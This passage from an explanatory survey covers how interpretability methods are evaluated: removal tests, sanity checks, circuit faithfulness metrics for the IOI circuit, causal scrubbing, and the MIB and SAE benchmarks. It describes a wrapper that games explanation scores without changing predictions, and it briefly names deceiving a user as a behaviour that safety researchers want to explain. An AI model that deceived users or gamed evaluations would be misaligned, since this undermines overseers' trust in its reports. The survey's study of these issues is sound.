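*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator removes the highest-ranked inputs from the training and test examples, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. The new model has learned from examples with gaps, so gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. In a test on artificial data where the informative inputs were removed last, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone, as it should, because the inputs removed up to that point were uninformative.

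ROAR measures how much information about the correct answer remains in the data. The original model may rely on the word "ammonia", but once that word is removed, the retrained model may do just as well using "fumes" elsewhere in the text. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every redundant input is removed. Hsia and colleagues reasonably object that the retrained model is not the one people wanted to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, which can favour smoother maps over more informative ones. ROAR also requires a lot of training. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and level of removal, so testing five methods at five levels would take 125 training runs, which is impractical for a large language model.

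A fix that takes less computation is to fill the gap with something plausible, for instance by having another model complete the picture or sentence. The score then measures the difference between the original content and its replacement. If the other model fills in "cleaning with bleach and ___" by putting "ammonia" back, the input is unchanged, and a word that was essential to the refusal will appear irrelevant.

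The remaining option is to train the model to tolerate removal. Hase and colleagues proposed adding randomly masked copies of each training example to the training data. The scores then describe a differently trained model, which may rely on different words than the original. That is no problem if the developer deploys this new model, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing one. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026).

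### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that the scores can be a very poor measure of an explanation's quality. They placed a wrapper around a classifier, with a detector trained to distinguish complete texts, the highlighted words alone, and texts without those words. The wrapper passed complete texts to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. It reported a confidence of 0 in the original answer for texts without their highlighted words, and 1 for the highlighted words alone.

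On the film reviews, comprehensiveness rose as follows:

| Method of highlighting | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlighting with the wrapper scored far higher than LIME without it. On the reviews, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 in every case. On MultiRC and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the score shifted by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector sometimes misjudged complete texts. The sufficiency gap improved much less on the reviews, from 0.11 to 0.09 for attention weights, because the classifier was already confident when given only the highlighted words.

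The wrapper does make a different model, and its high comprehensiveness correctly describes how that model treats incomplete texts. But users care about complete texts, and the experiment shows that a model's behaviour on incomplete texts may reveal nothing about its behaviour on complete ones. Scores are safer for comparing two heat maps of the same fixed model than for comparing models whose developers want high scores.

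Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X, a set of scores, to prevent a related trick, in which the highlighted words are just a code for the answer. It uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the correct label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues defeated it by highlighting whichever words in the text were most typical of the predicted label in the training data, a method that uses nothing about the classifier except its answer. With ten highlighted words, the EVAL-X model reached 83.7% accuracy, against 92.5% for the classifier on full texts, and a drop that small doesn't count as evidence of a code. EVAL-X therefore measures whether the words predict the label, which they can do even if they didn't influence the classifier.

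### Comparing with a randomised model

Another approach is to change the model and keep the input the same. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should look different once that learning is removed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea for heat maps of images.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random values, both cumulatively from the output layer down to the input and one layer at a time. After each step, it compares the new heat map with the original, using rank correlations between the scores and measures of visual similarity. The second test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the images, so the test compares its heat maps with those of a network trained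 on the true labels.

Gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight broad regions, passed the test. Guided BackProp failed. It discards negative values at each step of the gradient calculation, which produces sharp, attractive maps, but these maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. The maps from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

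Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. Randomising the model's weights changed which pixels counted for and against the answer, and the correlation between the signed scores before and after fell to about zero. But the map for one picture still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so a person could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

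Later researchers accepted the principle behind the check but questioned what a failure means. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks without this problem. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp, which had failed the original check, passed this one. Its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for networks without this training. The evidence is mainly example images, but a few clear examples are enough to show that Guided BackProp can depend on what a network has learned.

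*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further problems. The measure of visual similarity gives noisy maps excellent scores, because a map of random dots resembles no other map. Randomising from the output down also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the grass in a picture, later layers can't either, so a faithful map should ignore the grass both before and after the later layers are randomised. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising a layer sometimes barely changed the output.

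Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation check with a removal test, in which they covered parts of the image with a blurred copy. Guided BackProp, which had done badly on the randomisation check, clearly outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the removal test. The two kinds of test can therefore rank methods in opposite orders, though this doesn't establish that Guided BackProp is faithful, since the removal test has its own flaws.

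Even a changed map may mean little. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classified electrocardiograms equally well but had started training from different random values, and found that their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The check is still useful for rejecting methods that ignore the model altogether, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass. Researchers have since applied the idea to sparse autoencoders.

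### Tasks with known answers

Yona and Greenfeld could call the espresso map correct because they had built the task. The biggest problem in this area is that nobody knows the right heat map for an ordinary model. Synthetic tasks solve it by letting the researcher plant a signal, train a model until it is accurate, and check whether the attribution method finds the signal.

However, knowing which parts of the input determine the answer in the data shows what the model relies on only if the model has no other way to succeed. In the espresso task, the network's accuracy was about 77%, so something other than the planted signal must explain its mistakes. Planted signals also tend to be few and separate, while real text is full of redundant cues and words that matter only in combination, such as "bleach" and "ammonia". An explanation method's success on a simple planted task is therefore weak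 evidence that it will work on a language model.

People can also disagree about what the known answer is. Suppose sensor A records a patient's signal plus background noise, while sensor B records only the noise. The best model computes A − B. Sensor B, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, has no statistical association with the illness, but the model needs it to cancel the noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, for assigning importance to such variables, and extends the criticism to deletion tests. The criticism is right if the map is supposed to show which measurements are related to the illness, but a map that is supposed to show what the model uses would be unfaithful if it left out B. Designers of a synthetic benchmark have to decide which of these the map should show before they can mark an answer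 as wrong.

### An impossibility result

Some methods come with mathematical guarantees, which might seem to make testing unnecessary. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are *complete*, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Some evaluators use this sum to test faithfulness, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods pass this test trivially. The two methods are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

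*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these properties can make the scores useless for predicting how the model responds to a change. Suppose a model approves loans based on income alone, and an applicant's probability of approval is 0.6, the same as the average over the baseline. Completeness forces the score for income to be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Near the applicant's income, the probability could be rising or falling, because the model's behaviour at much higher or lower incomes can always bring the average back to 0.6. The score is zero in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether earning more would help.

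The theorem covers any conclusion that a user draws from the scores alone. It bounds how often the user can be right about both kinds of model:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, sensitivity is the rate of correctly detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the bound. The result holds under these conditions:

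- The attribution method is complete and linear.
- The possible models include ones that behave in a given way near the input and differently further away. Moderately large neural networks qualify.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The user wants a guarantee for every possible model, so the worst case counts.

Explanation methods might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising a feature's value would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient sometimes did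 much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

These networks were small by current standards, and none processed language. The theorem also concerns features that vary over a range. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The result therefore does not show that SHAP fails to identify words whose deletion would change an answer, though it does mean that a zero score is not proof that a feature has no influence.

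Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which the watermark matters, without false alarms. Simpler questions take far fewer runs. A developer can find out whether a chat model would still refuse a request without the word "ammonia" by deleting the word and running the request again.

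### Current benchmarks and practice

Software for these tests is easy to find, but Seth and Sankarapu (2025) find gaps in all the main options they review in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*. Quantus is designed for image classifiers, OpenXAI relies on synthetic data, and the M4 benchmark measures faithfulness but not whether explanations stay stable under small changes. Captum provides attribution methods but no standard way to compare results across models. For text, ferret covers methods such as SHAP and LIME, and Inseq handles models that generate text. Seth and Sankarapu judge that existing frameworks still cannot handle the reasoning of large language models, or models that combine text and images. They also warn that most scores have several adjustable settings, so a researcher can change them until a favoured method wins.

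Their position paper includes no experiments of its own, but the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that practice is equally unsettled. Only 35.3% of respondents had used quantitative measures to evaluate their explanations, and 38.2% had relied on sanity checks. Another 23.5% said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty. These percentages are rough because the survey had only 34 respondents. Evaluation appears more common in published research. In a set of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, a language model classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness. Those claims could refer to any of the tests above.

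Removal tests only check where the important information is, so even a heat map that passes all of them may not tell the user what that information is. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, one of the peaks in an electrocardiogram. The network might be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing, and a cardiologist would draw different conclusions from each. Deleting the whole wave cannot show which property mattered, so an evaluator would have to change one at a time.

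## Testing a claimed circuit inside the model

Researchers check a claimed circuit with ablation and activation patching, and their usual test case is a circuit in GPT-2 Small. Removal tests on inputs cannot check a circuit because they don't examine the model's internals.

### A circuit that picks the right name

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by its logit difference, which in this example is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences,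 and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and writing down the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. The main groups are:

- *Duplicate token heads* and *induction heads*, which act at the second "John" and signal where the first one was.
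- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John), which carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
- *Name mover heads*, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- *Negative name mover heads*, which work against the name movers by lowering the score of the name they attend to.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to the component they were studying. If this had a large effect on the logit difference, they added the head to the circuit.

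The circuit covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and the model could not do the task when they ablated every MLP after the first layer. The circuit therefore explains how information moves between words but leaves much of the other computation unexplained.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with an average. They used averages instead of zeros because later components may depend on a head's usual output. They computed the averages from sentences with three different names, so the averages preserve the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but not which name appears twice.

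Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, F(C) that of the circuit alone, and C∖K the circuit after the researcher also ablates a set of its heads, K. A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56. A large gap would have meant that heads outside the circuit also matter to the task.

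A circuit is *complete* if it still matches the model when the same heads are missing from both. For every possible K, this gap should be small:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

If a circuit fails the completeness test, the model has relevant components that the circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only one of them is faithful. But if that route is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly using the other route.

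GPT-2 Small has such backups. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these heads, called *backup name movers*, to the circuit. Lin and Liu want researchers to rule out dormant routes of this kind before they interpret a patching result.

The circuit still failed the hardest version of the test. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps, but a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The heads in the subsets it found came from several groups and usually formed no pattern the researchers could interpret.

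A circuit is *minimal* if it contains no irrelevant heads. For every head v, there should be some K that makes this difference large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The test allows a choice of K, since a backup head may have no effect until the main heads are removed. A head that makes no difference under any K does not belong in the circuit. All the heads passed, but the standard was lenient because some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

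Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, and found it about as faithful as the full one. Tests on random subsets showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. A paper that reports only faithfulness therefore gives readers little reason to prefer its circuit to a simpler one.

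The circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. If the model discards whichever name appears twice, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, but the prediction was specific and could have failed.

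### One circuit, several scores

A gap of 0.46 is hard to compare with a gap on another task, so later researchers often rescale it. Let m(M) be the full model's logit difference, m(C) the circuit's, and m(∅) the value when everything is ablated:

normalised faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The following invented figures show the same circuit under two kinds of ablation:

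| | Full model | Everything ablated | Circuit alone | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 / 3.8 = 0.87 |
| Ablation 2 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.60 |

Only the replacement values differ, yet one score looks like a success and the other looks mediocre.

The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A circuit can score above 1 when it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Such a circuit does the task better than the model does, so it describes the model poorly.

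Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much these choices matter for the real IOI circuit. Their score was the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit retained, which Wang and colleagues had put at 87%. It changed as follows:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With the circuit's token positions specified, the median was well over 100%.
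- Using activations from one other sentence instead of an average lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ignoring the token positions specified in the circuit lowered it.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging, instead of averaging first, raised it.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections, so the test of connections fits their claim best. But on that test, the circuit overshoots the model.

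Averages also hid large differences between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this extreme when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Replacing attention heads' outputs with zeros removes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply it. Replacing them with their average over sentences with three names preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Because these are different tasks, Miller and colleagues don't conclude that one ablation is correct. A claim about a circuit is incomplete until it specifies which task the circuit performs. The seven earlier papers they reviewed all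 used different combinations of settings, and other researchers have compared 15,840 specifications of the analysis on the IOI task.

Differences in method can also produce contradictory explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that disagreed about how a network performed a task. A third study found that both were partly right but that their experiments were not comparable. Lan and colleagues advise researchers to repeat patching with several sets of prompts and report how the results vary.

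### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues propose three scores for any set of components, S. In these formulas, P is average performance on the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − P(S ablated) / P(full model)

sufficiency = P(everything except S ablated) / P(full model)

specificity = |drop on the target behaviour| / sum of |drops| on the target and control behaviours

The drops in the last formula are the losses in performance when S is ablated. For necessity and sufficiency, Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random components of the same size. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, and the researcher tests a 26-head circuit and 26 heads picked at random (the figures are again invented):

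| | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 − 0.6/4.0 = 0.85 | 1 − 3.6/4.0 = 0.10 |
| Sufficiency | 3.5/4.0 = 0.88 | 0.3/4.0 = 0.08 |

The control matters because 26 heads are 18% of those in GPT-2 Small, and losing any 26 could harm the model. If the random heads had scored 0.80 for necessity, the circuit's 0.85 would mean very little.

Suppose that ablating the circuit lowers performance by 3.4 on the target behaviour and by 1.0 and 0.6 on two control tasks. The specificity score is the target's share of the total drop, 3.4/5.0 = 0.68. This score depends heavily on the choice of controls, and a researcher who chose only tasks that the ablation doesn't affect would get a perfect 1. The drops must also be measured in comparable units.

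Backups can make the necessity score misleadingly low. The name movers in GPT-2 Small would score only about 0.05, although they normally do the copying.

Sufficiency resembles normalised faithfulness but doesn't subtract the score of the fully ablated model. Under Ablation 2 above, the circuit's sufficiency is 2.0/4.0 = 0.50, compared with a normalised faithfulness of 0.60.

### Statistical tests that a circuit can fail

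None of these scores comes with a threshold for rejecting a circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore designed three strict statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*. On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- *Independence*. After the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's performance should be statistically independent of the original model's.
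- *Minimality*. Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from models built with a tool called Tracr, each designed to run a known program. The other four came from trained models. These circuits repeat earlier text (induction), complete the documentation of Python code (docstring), choose a year later than a given one (greater-than), and perform the IOI task.

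| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit can retain 87% of the model's performance and still fail the equivalence test. If it scores slightly lower than the model on almost every sentence, it loses almost every comparison. The minimality results also conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues tested heads and could choose a K for each head such that removing it had a large effect, whereas Shi and colleagues tested individual connections against random ones.

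Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because the starting assumption is that the circuit has the ideal property, and the circuit fails only if the data provide enough evidence against that. A small dataset therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues also designed more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. They conclude that the circuits from trained models, though not ideal, are far from random collections of parts.

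### Testing what the parts compute

A circuit can pass all these tests even if its description is wrong. The tests show which heads matter, but not that the S-inhibition heads carry the position of the first "John". To test that claim, a researcher has to compare the network with an algorithm.

*Causal abstraction* is a formal account of what makes an algorithm a good explanation of a network: changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers usually test for it with *interchange interventions*, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate with two-digit addition:

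1. The researcher writes down an algorithm. Here, it adds the units, carries a one if necessary, and then adds the tens.
2. The researcher proposes a place in the network that stores the carried digit.
3. The test uses two sums, such as 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and 30 + 47, which doesn't.
4. The algorithm calculates 17 + 25 using the carry of 0 from the other sum. The result is 32 instead of 42.
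5. The network processes 17 + 25, with the activations at the proposed place copied from its run on 30 + 47.
6. If the network also answers 32, the pair counts as a match.

The share of matches over many pairs is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A high accuracy is stronger evidence than an ablation, because the algorithm predicts a particular wrong answer, which general damage to the network would rarely produce. But the test covers only the algorithm and location the researcher thought of. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong pairing may miss causal structure.

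*Causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on swaps that should make no difference. As Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains, a hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. The test has four steps:

1. The researcher states what information each part of the network carries.
2. For each part, the researcher finds other inputs that would give it the same information if the hypothesis were true.
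3. The researcher replaces the part's activations with those from one of these inputs, chosen at random. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take activations from any input.
4. If the network's behaviour changes, the hypothesis is missing something.

Wang and colleagues used both kinds of swap to test their hypothesis that the duplicate token and induction heads signal the position of the first "John", whatever the name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the position, it was at least 88% of that effect. These results support the claim that the heads signal the position and not the name.

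A vague hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing too easily. The hypothesis that every part of the model depends on the entire input, for example, permits no swaps, so the behaviour cannot change. A good result is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allowed many swaps. The full method also takes a lot of computation, because it treats every path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues say this often makes it impractical. Redwood Research demonstrated the method on induction in a small language model and on a model that checks whether brackets balance.

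### When the mapping does the work

Step 2 of the addition example assumes that the researcher can locate the carried digit in the model's activations. Information is rarely confined to a few separate neurons, so researchers use an *alignment map* to convert the activations into new coordinates. They make the swap there and convert the result back. The best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

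Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that this freedom can make the test uninformative, because any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Their proof rests on fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that the right activations can produce any output. A flexible enough map can then, in effect, identify the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that give the required answer.

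Their experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. On the IOI task, they achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy with language models that had random weights. They also aligned the IOI algorithm with the smallest of the openly available Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, but only by assuming that models store information linearly. That assumption is doubtful, because Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that models store some concepts nonlinearly. They offer no principled rule for how complex a map may be.

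Given this finding, a high accuracy is hard to interpret unless the paper states how flexible the map was. Most published work uses linear maps, so the finding doesn't discredit every result from interchange interventions. Running the same procedure on a randomised network is an obvious control, as it is for heat maps. The complexity of the map may also be informative, because Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed.

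### Models with known circuits

Researchers can also evaluate circuit-finding methods on a model whose circuit is known. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so a good method should recover the connections that the program needs.

Even then, there may be more than one correct circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr model that calculates, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input therefore does no harm, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential.

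Three circuit-finding methods appeared to make mistakes when earlier researchers graded them against the circuit implied by zero ablation, although the methods themselves relied on swaps or approximations of swaps. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the methods to score connections and graded all three against the circuit implied by swaps. All three recovered it perfectly.

A compiled program is much tidier than a trained network, so success on Tracr models may not carry over to trained ones. InterpBench instead trains a model to implement a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues built such a model for the IOI task and measured how well each method ranked connections in the circuit above those outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Patching each connection in turn, which measures its individual effect exactly, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues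 suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that individual effects may not reliably predict the effect of ablating many connections together.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

That model is one of five in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues created because researchers rarely put new methods through the same tests. The others are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each input has a fixed counterpart for patching, and the final scores come from a private test set.

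MIB has two tracks. The *circuit localisation* track compares methods for finding circuits. Since a larger circuit usually has an advantage, each method must supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark plots normalised faithfulness, f, against the proportion of connections, k, and calculates two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (the circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (the circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. MIB approximates both by joining the measured points with straight lines. With a few invented points, the calculation looks like this:

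| Connections kept (k) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (f) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each strip's area is its width times the average of its two heights:

CPR = 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.33 + 0.55 = 0.99

CMD = 0.07 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.17

The circuits first fall short of the model and then overshoot it. These errors cancel out in the CPR, which is almost exactly 1, but CMD counts both. The example also shows that both scores give little weight to small circuits. More than half of the CPR comes from circuits that contain at least half the model, while circuits with up to 10% of the connections, which a person might hope to understand, account for only a tenth of the horizontal axis.

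The best method overall was a form of edge attribution patching. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, averaging them over several steps as Integrated Gradients does. Its CMD was 0.01 for IOI in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.74 for random circuits, and 0.22 on the harder science questions. Methods that learn which connections to switch off were competitive where they were practical to run.

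These results depend partly on the choice of ablation. Methods did better when they searched for circuits with the same kind of ablation that MIB uses for scoring, as Mueller and colleagues expected. The rankings might change if MIB scored with a different kind.

The *causal variable localisation* track uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find a variable such as the carried digit. DAS, which learns from the proposed algorithm, generally did best. SAE features were no better than the model's raw neurons. When the variable was the position of the correct option in the easier science questions, average accuracy in Llama 3.1 was 74% for DAS, 69% for neurons and 55% for SAE features.

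Finding the carried digit was harder. DAS averaged 54% in Llama 3.1 and reached 65% in the best layer, while no method did well in Gemma 2. Either the methods failed to locate the digit or the models don't use the assumed algorithm to add, and we can't tell which from the score alone. MIB also excludes inputs that the model gets wrong, so this track doesn't test explanations of the model's mistakes.

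### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing language models invited researchers to compete on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for finding causal variables.

Mondorf and colleagues won on CPR by averaging the scores of four existing methods. They reached 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for MIB's overall winner, but their entry covered only three combinations of model and task. Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMD scores. They recalculated each connection's score on many resamples of the data and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, their CMD was worse than an older method's (0.45 against 0.09).

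A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' outputs favored the right answer far more strongly than the model's did. CPR measures how well a method finds helpful components, not how well the circuits describe the model. The same team's CMD on that task was 0.03, but that score must come from different circuits, because a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43.

In the other track, Arad and colleagues report substantial gains from non-linear methods. Given what Sutter and colleagues found, these gains could come from better access to the model's variables or from maps that do more of the calculation themselves. Scoring the same methods on randomised models would help distinguish these explanations.

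### What the benchmarks leave out at frontier scale

The largest model in any of these benchmarks has 8 billion parameters, and none is a frontier model. Even at this size, Mueller and colleagues found it impractical to patch every connection individually in Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. Their best-performing method is much faster because it approximates the results of patching, but nobody can check the approximation in models where the exact results are impractical to compute.

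The tasks are also far from what safety researchers most want to explain. They have short answers that can be scored with a logit difference, and each input has a counterpart that differs in one known respect. None of these benchmarks tests a circuit for a long chain of reasoning, a sequence of tool calls, or an attempt to deceive a user. When an AI agent spends an hour on a programming task, it isn't clear what the counterpart run would be, or which of the agent's thousands of tokens to score.

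## Testing descriptions of neurons and features

A circuit built from SAE features is only as readable as the labels on those features, such as the "harmful request" label in the bleach example. The features may leave out part of what the model computes, in which case even perfect labels would give an incomplete account. Or they may capture the computation well but have false labels. Researchers test for these two problems in different ways, and a feature set that passes one kind of test can fail the other.

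### Whether the features preserve the computation

In symbols, an SAE turns activations, x, into a longer list of features, h, and rebuilds the activations as x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The W and b terms are numbers learned in training, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each feature's value is either zero or positive. In the basic design, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a weighted penalty on feature activity. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active at once.

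One measure of the error is the *unexplained variance*, where x̄ is the average activation and both sums run over many tokens:

unexplained variance = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Suppose a single activation has the values 2, 4 and 9 on three tokens, and the SAE reconstructs them as 3, 4 and 8. The squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The squared distances from the average, 5, add up to 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. The SAE therefore leaves 2/26, or about 8%, of the variance unexplained.

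That measure treats all errors alike, though the model may ignore some of them and depend heavily on others. *Loss recovered* measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. The experimenter replaces the activations with the SAE's version during a run and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as

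loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

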